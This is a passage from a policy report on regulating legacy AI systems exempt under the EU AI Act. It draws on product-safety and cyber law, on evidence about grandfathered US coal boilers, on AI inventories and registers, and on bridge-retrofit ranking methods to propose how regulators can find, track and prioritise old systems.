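The AI Act took the idea of substantial modification from EU product-safety law. The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on that law, sets three criteria for treating a changed product as new. The *CRA draft guidance*, the Commission's March 2026 draft on the Cyber Resilience Act, quotes them:

- The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
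- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
- Someone makes the product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

The Blue Guide's criterion on hazard and risk is the most useful for AI because it concerns changes that create a new hazard or increase risk. The AI Act refers only to changes that affect compliance, without distinguishing improvements from deteriorations. The Blue Guide also treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and it does not require new tests of aspects that the change does not affect.

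Medical-device law offers a closer parallel, because regulators there also have to decide which changes matter for products approved under older rules. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group has published guidance on this, MDCG 2020-3, which according to CERRE contains a decision flowchart and examples of software changes that do and do not count as significant. Similar examples for AI would help inspectors and engineers more than another abstract definition. But the devices MDCG 2020-3 covers already hold certificates under the older directives, so it does not solve the problem of the missing baseline.

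The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar structure to Article 111(2). Its main duties apply to products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The Commission published its final guidance on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), an inspector has to consider whether an update creates new ways to attack the product or changes the potential impact of known attacks. An update that improves security without adding new risks or changing the product's purpose is not a substantial modification, even if the technical change is large. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* cites the Commission's example of a bug fix for an old smart TV, which does not bring the TV under the new law.

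However, Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the final guidance treats some security updates as potentially substantial. Examples are updates that materially alter data flows or add connections that outsiders can reach, if the original risk assessment did not foresee these changes.

An AI regulator could adopt the same approach by looking for new ways an update could harm people. CERRE recommends borrowing the method rather than the thresholds, since the Cyber Resilience Act covers only cybersecurity. The comparison is also harder for AI, because fixing a security flaw rarely makes another user less secure, but reducing a hiring model's errors for one group can increase them for another.

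### When adding a safeguard ends the exemption

A strict reading of the AI Act could discourage providers from making legacy systems safer. Suppose an exempt hiring tool rejects applicants automatically. Its vendor could spend €20,000 on a feature that sends borderline cases to a person, which would prevent €300,000 of expected harm. Because the feature affects the high-risk requirement for human oversight, it could count as a substantial modification under a literal reading and end the exemption. If full compliance costs another €400,000, the vendor would have to spend €420,000 to add the feature. Even a vendor that had to pay for all the harm would not add it, unless the rest of the compliance work prevented at least €120,000 of further harm. If the feature did not end the exemption, the same vendor would add it and save €280,000.

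A court would probably reject the literal reading, since the test in the Blue Guide is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the risk. But vendors must decide before any court rules, and many AI safeguards have effects besides reducing risk. CERRE lists filters, safety thresholds and human oversight arrangements among the changes that may affect compliance. A filter that blocks dangerous medical advice may also block some good advice, and a correction for bias changes which applicants the tool rejects. A cautious lawyer could easily advise a vendor to leave such a system as it is.

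In a paper for CERRE, Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg warns that too broad a definition would discourage providers from improving their systems, and he recommends that routine changes should generally not count. Technology companies would benefit from this recommendation. CERRE has corporate members, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the paper's series, though the paper attributes its views solely to Schnurr. His argument about incentives is sound, and pollution law offers precedents for the problem. But "routine" is too generous a test for legacy systems, because retraining a hiring system is routine and can still change who gets a job.

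Vendors have less incentive to leave a system alone in two situations. Changes made before the cut-off date do not count, so the vendor of an Annex III system can add safeguards without risking the exemption if it releases the improved version by 2 December 2027. Regulators should tell vendors this now. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 anyway, so their vendors gain only a few years by avoiding improvements. The incentive is strongest for private systems after the cut-off date, because their exemption has no end date.

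The most direct remedy is a published rule (a "safe harbour") that updates made only for safety do not end the exemption. The Commission's treatment of security updates is a good model. The rule also needs to guard against vendors hiding new features in safety updates. The Cyber Resilience Act does this by judging a feature update the same way whether or not it comes with a security update (SpringLex, 2024).

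A safe harbour for AI could require that the update adds no new purpose, no new function beyond the safeguard and no new kind of personal data. The provider would test the old and new versions on the same cases and keep the results for each affected group. Total errors would have to fall, and no group's error rate could rise above a limit set in advance. This would be more practical than a rule that no group may do even slightly worse, which would exclude many useful corrections for bias. Providers could still choose favourable test cases, so inspectors would need the right to use their own.

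The Commission could include such a rule in its planned guidelines. The guidelines would not bind the courts, so some legal risk would remain, but a vendor could expect national authorities to follow them. A safe harbour would also make it easier to keep a legacy system in use for longer, with its other defects, but that is better than keeping the same system in use without the safeguard.

Another remedy is to limit the new duties to the part that changed. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, Orrick explains, a substantial modification to a product from before December 2027 does not mean the whole product must comply. In the hiring example, the vendor would then have to show only that the new review feature met the requirements. This works well for a feature that engineers can separate from the rest of the system, such as a log of decisions, but badly for a retrained model, which affects every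 decision. Limiting the duties this way would probably also require amending the AI Act, since recital 39 calls for full compliance after any significant change.

### Records that show whether a system has changed

An inspector can rarely tell from a product's name or version number whether it is still the same system. Gazeta Prawna recommends that companies keep supplier contracts, version documents, instructions for use, test results and records of decisions to use the system differently. It warns that a company that has expanded a system over several years without full records may be unable to show whether it is still the same. A company can change a system without installing a new program, for example by connecting it to another source of data or by relying on it for decisions when it previously only gave advice.

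For an AI system, the inspector should also ask for:

- a saved copy of the model and its settings from the cut-off date
- the name and version of any general-purpose model underneath it, with the dates of any replacements
- the data sources and dates of each retraining
- a history of changes to scoring weights, filters, thresholds and written instructions to the model
- error rates before and after each update, separately for the groups it affects.

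The provider will hold some of these records and the deployer will hold others. In CERRE's hiring example, the vendor knows when it replaced the underlying model, but the retailer may be the only one that knows it changed the weights or started using the tool for promotions. The inspector should therefore ask both companies and compare their answers.

The most direct check is to run the same cases through both versions. An inspector could rank 1,000 past job applications with the cut-off version and the current one, then see who moved on or off the shortlist. Large differences would call for an explanation even if the paperwork described only minor updates. Similar results would not prove the system was unchanged, since the applications might not include the people the update affects, such as applicants for a type of job the retailer had not advertised before.

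This check is possible only if someone has kept the old version. The provider of an exempt system may have no duty under the AI Act to keep it, and a cloud provider may delete it after an upgrade. Regulators should ask providers to save a copy at the cut-off date and tell them that anyone who later claims an exemption will need evidence that it still applies. Storing a copy costs little, so if a provider refuses, the regulator has a reason to examine its system early.

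## What past exemptions did to old equipment

The US Clean Air Act exempts old coal-fired boilers until they undergo a major modification, with no fixed end date. The AI Act exempts private high-risk systems on much the same terms. Congress created the boiler programme, called New Source Review, in 1977, so economists have had decades to study how owners responded. The evidence on boilers is therefore a better guide to the effects of such exemptions than anything yet available on AI.

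### Why old boilers stayed in use

From 1971, new boilers had to limit their sulphur dioxide emissions, which owners could do by burning low-sulphur coal. New Source Review went further and required large new boilers at power stations to remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise produce, which in practice meant installing a scrubber. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites official estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. Power-station boilers did not need a scrubber if their construction had begun before 18 September 1978.

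More than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018, although legislators had expected the exempt boilers to wear out after about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker had predicted in a hearing that most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years.

Stavins explains such delays with a simple investment model. A machine costs more to maintain each year, and its owner retires it when maintenance costs as much as the machine earns. Firms build new machines only if lifetime earnings will cover the construction cost. A rule that makes new machines more expensive therefore delays construction until output prices rise, and the higher prices make it worth keeping old machines longer.

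Suppose a boiler's annual maintenance cost starts at zero and rises by $1 million a year. If boilers earn $30 million a year before maintenance, owners retire them after 30 years. By then, ignoring interest, each boiler has made $450 million after maintenance, which just covers the cost of building it. Now suppose a scrubber requirement raises the cost of a new boiler to $612 million. Nobody will build one until boilers earn about $35 million a year, and at that level of earnings the owners of exempt boilers will keep them for about 35 years instead of 30.

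Scrubbers also use electricity and chemicals, so a boiler without one is cheaper to run. Utilities normally use their cheapest plants most, so they have a reason to run exempt boilers for more hours each year, as well as to keep them in service for more years.

The model assumes competitive markets, but regulators set the prices of most US utilities. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) notes that if utilities could have passed on every cost immediately, the exemption might not have affected retirements. But prices adjusted slowly, and regulators allegedly set returns on investment too low, so utilities still had reasons to avoid building expensive plants.

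According to court documents, a Duke Energy representative admitted that by the late 1980s some of the company's exempt plants were often or always out of service. Companies would normally have scrapped such plants, but Duke replaced or redesigned boiler parts between 1988 and 2000, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

### What the boiler data show

Exempt boilers ran for fewer hours on average than newer ones, and more of them had retired, but they were also older and smaller, so these averages suggest the opposite of the exemption's actual effect. To separate the effect of the exemption from the effect of age, Bialek and colleagues collected data on 1,238 boilers at 429 power plants from 1985 to 2017. They compared exempt boilers with regulated ones while controlling for age, size, state sulphur rules, pollution permit prices and growth in electricity demand.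 The comparison was easier because New Source Review began applying to smaller industrial boilers years after it applied to large power-station boilers, so boilers of similar age could face different rules.

The same four researchers later revised their estimates. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, the journal version (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), finds larger effects on the boilers but far smaller damages.

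| Estimated effect of the exemption | 2022 working paper | 2025 journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Extra operating hours per boiler per year | 787 | About 1,150 |
| Reduction in the yearly chance of retirement | 1.5 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points |
| The same reduction in relative terms | 84% | 60% |
| Highest estimate of yearly damage from sulphur dioxide | $65 billion | $2.5 billion |

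If the exemption cut the yearly chance of retirement by 2.4 percentage points, from 4% to 1.6%, then 72 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44 without the exemption.

Regulators should not use the $65 billion figure, which still circulates. In the working paper it applied only to 1998, and the estimate for 2017 was slightly above $10 billion. Bialek and colleagues also acknowledged that their method tended to overstate total damage, because it valued every ton of pollution at the harm done by one additional ton. The revised figure is 26 times lower. The evidence that exempt boilers ran longer and harder is therefore much firmer than any estimate of the resulting damage to society.

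According to the working paper's abstract, exempt boilers would have emitted a third less each year under New Source Review, but its introduction gives a reduction of "up to 70%". The one-third figure matches 1998, when the boilers in the calculation emitted 5.2 million tons and would have emitted about 1.6 million tons less. The 70% figure is a maximum, and the paper doesn't say which year it refers to. It probably comes from a later year, when exempt boilers were much cleaner and a smaller saving was a larger share of what they still emitted. By 2017, the estimated saving had fallen to about 0.5 million tons. The one-third figure is therefore the better summary of the years when the exemption did most damage, although neither percentage applies to every year.

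Exempt boilers are older by definition, so some of the differences the study found may reflect their technology rather than the exemption. When the researchers compared only boilers from around the cut-off date, the effects were smaller but in the same direction. Too few of those boilers had retired to test survival reliably, which is the result that matters most here. But newer boilers were generally more efficient, which should have made the old ones less likely to survive, so the study may understate the exemption's effect.

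An exemption from one law matters less where another law already covers the same harm. The effects were weaker in states with their own strict sulphur limits and in counties that failed federal air-quality standards. The effect on operating hours was no longer statistically significant after 2010, when gas became cheap and new environmental rules were on the way.

### Whether owners stopped improving old plants

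Congress meant the modification rule to stop owners from rebuilding old plants indefinitely, but the rule also gave them a reason to avoid useful upgrades. In 2000, Detroit Edison proposed replacing worn turbine blades with a newer design that would have made two units more reliable and fuel-efficient. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that the replacement was a major modification. The company eventually kept its exemption by agreeing not to run the plant above its previous output.

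For years the agency had rarely enforced the rule. Then, in November 1999, the US government sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work done up to 20 years earlier. It sought penalties of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. The industry warned that strict enforcement would discourage maintenance and make plants less efficient.

Bushnell and Wolfram tested whether fear of enforcement affected coal plants by comparing plants with and without scrubbers. Losing an exemption would cost the owner little if the plant already had a scrubber, but a great deal if it didn't. If fear of enforcement mattered, the two groups should have diverged after 1998, when the agency began asking utilities about past work.

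*Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012) found that stricter enforcement reduced capital investment at the vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions. An earlier draft of the paper also found no decline in fuel efficiency. The damage the industry predicted did not appear.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because the draft treated only 1998 to 2002 as the period of strict enforcement, and a plant can postpone a new turbine for four years without much visible harm. The plants with scrubbers were also younger and larger than those without, although the researchers adjusted for this. For AI, the finding supports the concern that vendors will leave exempt systems unchanged, but it does not show that those systems will get worse as a result.

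Enforcement was also slow to clean up the old plants. According to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006), large units without scrubbers still made up 62% of US coal capacity in 2004. By then, legal settlements had committed owners to scrub or convert less than a tenth of that unscrubbed capacity. The council's committee could not say which of the futures it modelled was more likely. They ranged from one in which every such plant avoided the rule by deferring maintenance to one in which nearly all of them installed controls, converted or closed by 2020.

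### When the harm is temporary

The coal result does not hold for every kind of equipment. Bialek and colleagues cite a study of commercial printing and paint manufacturing that found no significant link between the exemption and the age of facilities. But a study in Stavins's review found that exemptions kept otherwise unprofitable organic chemical plants open.

With cars, by contrast, regulating only new ones did eventually work, although it took longer than people might have expected from the standards. US emissions standards made new cars more expensive, which encouraged people to keep old ones. Stavins describes an estimate by the economist Howard Gruenspecht that the 1981 standards reduced new car sales by 2% to 5% over the first five years. As a result, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher over the first four years than they would have been without the standards, but by 1990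 they were 4.5% lower because most of the old cars had gone. Hydrocarbon emissions followed the same pattern and ended up 15% lower.

Stavins concludes that exemptions are most harmful where equipment lasts a long time and newer versions are much cleaner. The harm is greater still if old equipment gets dirtier with age.

*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) models the earlier limits on new boilers, from which 87% of boilers were exempt in 1985. It separates two claims that critics of exemptions often combine: that exempting old equipment raises emissions, and that stricter limits on new equipment raise emissions by discouraging replacement. In the model, ending the exemption in 1985 would have cut sulphur dioxide emissions in 1995 by 60%. Tightening the limits on new boilers by 10% while keeping the exemption led owners to replace fewer old boilers, but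 it did not increase emissions. The cancelled replacements would also have burned coal, which limited how much they could have reduced emissions.

The 60% figure is less certain than a measured result because it comes from a simulation, which treats the limits as a tax on emissions. The reasoning still applies to AI, where an exemption that keeps an old system in use does harm only to the extent that the replacement would have been safer. A hospital that replaces a narrow, well-understood diagnostic program with a more capable general model may fix old faults and introduce new ones.

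### How long AI systems stay in service

There is much less evidence on how long AI systems stay in use than on how long boilers do, and individual examples can only suggest the range. OpenAI released text-davinci-003, one of its main commercial language models at the time, in November 2022 and shut it down less than 14 months later, in January 2024. Spain's police began using VioGén, a system that estimates the risk of repeated domestic violence, in 2007 and were still using a revised version more than 15 years later. A formula as simple as VioGén's may not count as AI under the AI Act, but public bodies have the same reasons to keep more complex systems. Staff know how to use them, other databases depend on them, and replacing them requires a new procurement.

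The difference depends largely on who decides when to retire the system. A company that runs a language model on its own servers pays for the hardware and decides when to retire the model, and its customers have no say. An exemption gives the company some reason to keep the old model, but it cannot use the same servers to run a better one.

A model that users can download may stay in use long after its developer has lost interest. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that people can run and adapt such models without depending on the original provider. By 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free tools let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers. Old models can therefore remain available indefinitely, but this doesn't show how many people keep using them.

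Gomes also argues that restricting access to AI models without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards unmonitored channels. His evidence concerns export controls and workplace bans on AI tools, not safety duties for new systems. Still, the incentive is similar to the one facing utilities, because an old copy on a local computer becomes more attractive if new models become more expensive or restricted.

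AI systems built into equipment or an organisation's procedures are the most like boilers, because replacing them is expensive even before a new law adds to the cost. The owner of a medical scanner is unlikely to replace the machine just because its image-analysis software is old. A hospital that replaces one of several connected systems must also retest the others.

Software can become less suitable with age, much as a boiler can get dirtier, even though software does not wear out. A credit-scoring model trained on borrowers from 2024 may judge borrowers in 2034 badly, because incomes, prices and lending habits will have changed. Rising maintenance costs eventually force a boiler's owner to decide whether to keep it, but a lender may not notice that its model is rejecting good applicants, since it never sees whether they would have repaid.

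### The case for regulating only new systems

If companies replace AI systems quickly, a regulator could leave legacy systems alone and wait. If companies replaced half of their systems each year, only one in eight of the original systems would be left after three years, and the rules for new systems would cover the replacements. A retrofit programme might take so long to organise that most of its targets would be gone before it began, and the regulator's staff would do more good by checking new systems properly. If companies replaced only 5% a year, 86% of the original systems would remain after three years.

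Rapid progress in AI strengthens this argument. A boiler from 1985 produced the same electricity as one from 1975, so a utility had little to gain from replacing the older one. A new AI system may do work that the old one could not, so a company that competes on the quality of its AI will probably upgrade even if the new version has to meet expensive requirements. The cost of compliance also matters. A scrubber was a major investment, but if the new duties add only 5% to the price of a hiring tool, few employers will keep their old one to avoid the increase.

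This is a good argument for leaving many commercial systems alone, but a short average service life can hide some systems that last much longer. Suppose 90% of systems last one year and 10% last 15 years. The average is only 2.4 years, but after the first year all the remaining legacy systems are long-lived ones, and these may well include systems used to decide on loans, benefits or medical care. A regulator needs to know which systems stay in use, as well as how quickly the typical one is retired.

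The EU's exemption also weakens the argument in a way that the Clean Air Act's did not. A utility that replaced an exempt boiler had to comply with New Source Review, whereas recital 39 lets a bank replace its copy of an exempt system with another exempt copy. The exemption's effect therefore depends on how long the vendor keeps selling the design, and replacing individual copies quickly may achieve nothing.

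Boiler owners also had little chance to qualify for an exemption at the last moment, because a coal boiler takes years to plan and build, whereas software companies can rush out a release before the cutoff.

### Where to expect the coal result

The boiler evidence applies best where the user controls the system, rarely needs new features and would have to pay a lot to replace it. The table shows how the main kinds of AI system compare on these criteria, assuming an exemption with no end date.

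| Kind of AI system | Who can keep it running | Likely effect of the exemption on its service life |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model on the provider's servers | The provider | Small, because old models tie up hardware and newer ones attract customers |
| Product built on such a model | The vendor, until the model's provider retires the model | Small to moderate |
| Downloaded model on the user's own computers | Each user | Potentially large for routine tasks, and hard to observe |
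| AI built into medical devices, lifts or industrial machines | The owner of the equipment | Large, but less harmful where older safety law already covers the risk |
| Purpose-built scoring system in a bank, insurer or public agency | The organisation using it, if it holds its own copy | Large |

These predictions are based on the incentive an exemption creates, and records of how long AI systems stay in use could prove them wrong. A bank that rebuilds its credit model every year would not prolong the life of an exempt system as coal utilities did, but a chatbot vendor that kept selling a 2027 version to cautious customers might.

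In the EU, the closest match to an exempt coal boiler is a credit-scoring system that a private bank runs on its own computers. A similar system in a public agency can delay compliance by only a few years, because its exemption ends in 2030. New Source Review had no such end date, and Bialek and colleagues use their results to warn against exempting long-lived equipment without a well-designed end to the exemption.

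## Finding out which AI systems are in service

A regulator cannot prioritise a bank's old credit-scoring system without knowing that the bank uses one. AI systems are harder to count than coal boilers, which stood in large, visible power stations. An AI system may be a few files on a company's server or one feature of its payroll software, so a company can use one without anyone outside knowing.

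Exempt systems are especially hard to find because the law that exempts them is usually also the one that requires registration. They are also older, so the buyer may have signed the contract before anyone thought to ask whether the product contained AI, and the staff who chose it may have left. A list built from new registrations will therefore mostly contain systems that already have to comply.

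### What the EU database leaves out

The AI Act requires a public EU database of high-risk systems, but most legacy systems will not be in it. Providers must register most Annex III systems before placing them on the market, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* (2026), an online edition of the registration rules. Article 111(2) exempts legacy systems from this duty, so they should appear in the database only once their exemption ends.

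The database also has gaps for new systems. It does not cover AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices and lifts. Systems in critical infrastructure go into national registers, and those for policing and migration go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Private deployers do not have to register their use, as the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its prototype database confirms. An entry can therefore show that a hiring tool exists, but not which companies use it.

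The database is also late. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission would not open it until the second half of 2027. He also noted that the July 2026 amendment had not postponed the article on registration, which could mean that companies already had to register from August 2026. But a company that launches a hiring tool in early 2027 has a good argument that it need not register, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027 and the tool therefore falls under the same exemption.

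The amendment shortened the entries for systems that providers classify as not high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this for some systems in sensitive areas, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task. The original annex, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, required these providers to summarise their reasons briefly and list the Member States where the system was available. The amendment removed both requirements. Providers still have to give their contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the Article 6(3) condition they rely on.

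Suppose a company sells a tool that sorts CVs and claims the task is purely procedural. An inspector in Lisbon can see the claim in the database, but not the reasons for it or whether the tool is on sale in Portugal. The Commission had proposed abolishing these entries. EDRi pointed out that authorities would then not have known which providers had exempted themselves.

The legislature wanted to reduce costs. Under recital 22 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, providers must still document their assessment, and authorities should be able to request it. This works if an authority has 20 such entries, but one with 2,000 has to choose which assessments to request, and the deleted summary would have helped. Journalists and campaigners have lost more, because the recital gives them no right to request the assessment.

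### What the US inventory shows

The US government publishes a more detailed list of its own AI. Agencies report each use of AI every year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), these reports should include systems in development, pilots, AI embedded in other software and AI that contractors run for the agencies. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not take part, and most basic and applied research is exempt. Agencies can report collectively on 20 common office uses, such as drafting documents and writing code, unless a particular use is high-impact.

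The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies rated 445 of them high-impact, including 215 at the Department of Veterans Affairs. About half of the uses, 1,818, were deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Most of the rest were still in development or already retired, so the total overstates the number of systems that might need a retrofit.

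The total is also a poor measure of growth. Government Executive reports a 105% increase over 2024, whereas FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* starts from a higher 2024 figure. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI and had started reporting research and development projects.

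Agencies decide for themselves whether a use is high-impact, which depends on whether AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. They decided that 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB's rules presume that they are. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank analysis, matched entries across years and found 32 uses that had lost their higher-risk label since 2024. Nine of these were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

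Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it is much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis. A regulator compiling a list should ask whether AI is part of the decision. A person who approves 200 AI recommendations an hour formally makes the decisions, but the AI may in practice determine most of them. The list should record what the person does, and the regulator should judge the risk later, when it ranks the systems.

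Information about safeguards is often missing for high-impact uses, where it matters most. Brookings found that more than 85% of those deployed lacked some of the required information on managing risk. Friedler said that Veterans Affairs, which has almost half of the high-impact uses, had published less about its safeguards than in 2024, though she acknowledged that it might still be taking the same care.

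### What auditors found missing

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined the tax agency's internal AI inventory and found quality problems in 62 entries. Nearly 10% of the uses had no status or stage of development listed, so a reader could not tell whether they were in operation. The agency had suspended its quality reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts.

The omissions were more serious. The inventory left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. Officials responsible for the contract said they had not known that the service used AI. The criminal investigation unit had also left out tools that gather online information to build cases. Some of its officials thought that listing them would reveal too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a separate, more detailed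 list with restricted access. The same arrangement would suit a regulator's list of police systems.

Some agencies published no AI inventory. The Small Business Administration produced none from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA falls short on mandated AI disclosure, GAO warns*. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, all in early development.

The UK and the Netherlands also publish registers of government algorithms. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which public bodies describe tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with people directly. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022 without a legal duty to publish, so a missing entry might mean only that a public body had not yet written one. Like the US inventory,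 both registers cover the public sector, so none of the three would reveal a private bank's credit-scoring system.

### The minimum record

A regulator needs nine facts about each system. The table compares them with the fields in the 2025 US inventory and in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* (2026), which lists the contents of an EU database entry.

| Fact | Why the regulator needs it | US inventory | EU database |
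|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To see what harm an error could do | Yes | Yes |
| Provider | To know whom to contact | Yes, for purchased systems | Yes |
| Underlying model and version | To find other systems with the same flaw | No | No |
| Date first in service | To check the exemption | Yes | No |
| Changes since then | To check whether the exemption has ended | No | No |
| Number of people affected each year | To estimate the scale of harm | No | No |
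| Human checks | To see who could catch an error | Partly, for high-impact uses | Only in the instructions for use, if at all |
| Planned retirement date | To avoid retrofitting a system about to close | No | No |
| Whether the provider can still update it | To see what kind of retrofit is possible | No | No |

Even a complete entry in the EU database would therefore leave out most of what a regulator needs to set priorities. The US inventory has better information on dates but does not record how many people a system affects. A chatbot that 50 employees use gets one line, the same as a fraud detector that checks 50 million tax returns.

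The number of people affected should include everyone the system assesses, not just the deployer's customers. If a hiring tool ranks 40,000 applicants a year for a supermarket chain that hires 2,000 of them, the figure is 40,000. The deployer is usually the only company that knows this number.

The record should show whether the provider can still update the system and, if so, whether it can do this remotely or each customer has to install the update. If the provider has gone out of business or deleted the training data, the deployer probably cannot get a corrected model, but can still add human review or stop using the system.

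Many systems in the US inventory use the same models. Government Executive found 102 federal uses of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 of Anthropic's Claude. The Trump administration later ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. The inventory has no field for the underlying model, so an agency that searched its inventory for Anthropic's name might miss another vendor's product built on Claude.

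The best solution is to keep three linked lists, one each for models, products and uses. The regulator could then raise a flaw in Copilot with Microsoft once, and still check human oversight separately in each of the 102 uses. If it listed only products, it would miss how oversight differs between uses, and if it listed only uses, it might investigate the same flaw 102 times.

Few deployers will be able to supply all nine facts at once. The US tax agency accepted entries with only a name, a contact and a business unit because it reasoned that a partial entry was better than none. GAO wanted key fields to be compulsory from the start. For legacy systems, the tax agency's approach is the better first step, because a long form gives people a reason not to report an old system. The regulator should then set a deadline for completing the entry, starting with systems that affect decisions about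 people.

### Finding systems that nobody has listed

The regulator should start by sending deployers a questionnaire. It should ask which software ranks, scores, flags or identifies people, and then find out how that software works, because asking "Do you use AI?" would have missed ID.me. The questionnaire should go to the departments that use the software as well as to the IT department, since a personnel office may have bought its own hiring tool.

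Private companies can argue that the AI Act does not require them to answer questions about exempt systems. The amended Act, published on EUR-Lex, gives equality bodies and other fundamental rights authorities access to documents that companies keep under it, but an exempt system may have no such documents. Under other laws, data protection authorities can demand records of how a company processes personal data, and bank supervisors can ask about credit models. An authority can also investigate whether an old system breaks the AI Act's bans.

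Procurement records can reveal systems that deployers have forgotten. GAO recommended that the US tax agency search its contracts, thousands of which it had not examined. Officials warned that a contract often describes the result the buyer wants without mentioning AI. Searches should therefore include words such as "matching", "risk score" and "identity verification", along with the names of known vendors. The agency already had software that could search the full text of its contracts. This method works best for public bodies, because a regulator has much less access to private contracts.

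Incident reports are a useful check because they come from outside the organisation that should have listed the system. The AI Act's reporting duty may not cover legacy systems, so the regulator also needs complaints to data protection authorities, court cases, press reports and reports under medical-device law. If a rejected applicant complains about a tool that is not on the list, the regulator should add it and ask the vendor who else uses it. But incident reports are a poor way to estimate how many systems exist, because people often do not know that software played a part in a decision.

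Companies that provide general-purpose models can help the regulator find the products built on them. A provider that runs its model on its own servers knows which business customers use each version, though it often doesn't know what they use it for. The regulator can ask the provider for these customers' names and send them the questionnaire. In the EU, a national authority would probably have to go through the Commission's AI Office, because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. Nobody has a complete customer list for models that people can download, so the regulator has to rely on deployers and vendors for those.

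### Checking the list

Comparing two methods gives a rough estimate of how many systems are still missing. Biologists use the same calculation to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If two searches find *a* and *b* systems, and *m* systems appear in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*.

Suppose a questionnaire finds 120 systems in a city's public services and a search of contracts finds 80, including 48 that the questionnaire also found. The estimated total is 120 × 80 / 48 = 200. Together they found 152 different systems, so both probably missed about 48. The formula assumes that being found by one method does not make a system more likely to be found by the other. AI hidden inside larger software is hard to find with either method, so the true number missing is likely to be higher.

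Some faults are visible in the list itself. A hospital that lists a chatbot but nothing inside its scanners or patient-record software has probably reported only the products sold as AI. Many unlinked entries for the same product suggest that each office has reported separately. A single entry can also cover several uses. GAO found one such entry for a tax tool developed to select returns for research audits, which two other units now used to choose whom to audit for non-compliance. The tax agency objected that the three uses had a similar goal, but they affect different taxpayers and may need different safeguards.

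Regulators should also check any sudden fall in the number of high-risk entries. Several US agencies changed their inventories around April 2026, when high-impact uses had to meet minimum safeguards or stop, and some removed the high-impact label. They may have had good reasons, but a regulator should keep the earlier entries and ask what changed in the system itself. It should also keep entries for retired systems, which OMB lets agencies drop after one year, because when one agency stops using a product, another may still use it.

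## Ranking systems by harm, vulnerability and redundancy

A regulator with a list of legacy systems has to decide which to deal with first. Highway engineers have had the same problem since 1971, when the San Fernando earthquake in California showed that bridges built to the standards of the time could fail even in a moderate earthquake. Money for strengthening them was limited, so the US Federal Highway Administration developed methods for ranking old bridges. *Seismic Retrofitting Manual for Highway Structures* (Buckle, Friedland and colleagues, 2006) explains the simplest method.

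### How engineers rank old bridges

Engineers first sort bridges into four categories by importance, remaining service life and the shaking expected at the site. Bridges in the lowest category need no retrofit, because they will soon close or because strong earthquakes are unlikely there. Every other bridge gets a vulnerability score *V* and a seismic hazard score *E*, each from 0 to 10, and its rank is

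*R* = *V* × *E*.

A vulnerability score of 10 means the bridge is highly prone to collapse. Engineers give one score to the bearings and the ledges that hold up the ends of each span, and another to the columns, abutments and soil, then use the higher score. They score the bearings and ledges separately because these fail most often and cost the least to fix. The hazard score rises with the strength of the expected shaking, including any effect of soft soil.

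The manual works through two bridges of the same length:

| | Concrete bridge (1968) | Steel bridge (1972) |
|---|---|---|
| Bearings and ledges | 5 | 10 |
| Columns, abutments and soil | 10 (capped from 12) | 7 |
| Vulnerability *V* | 10 | 10 |
| Hazard *E* | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Rank *R* | 43 | 33 |
| Vehicles a day | 65,000 | 20,000 |

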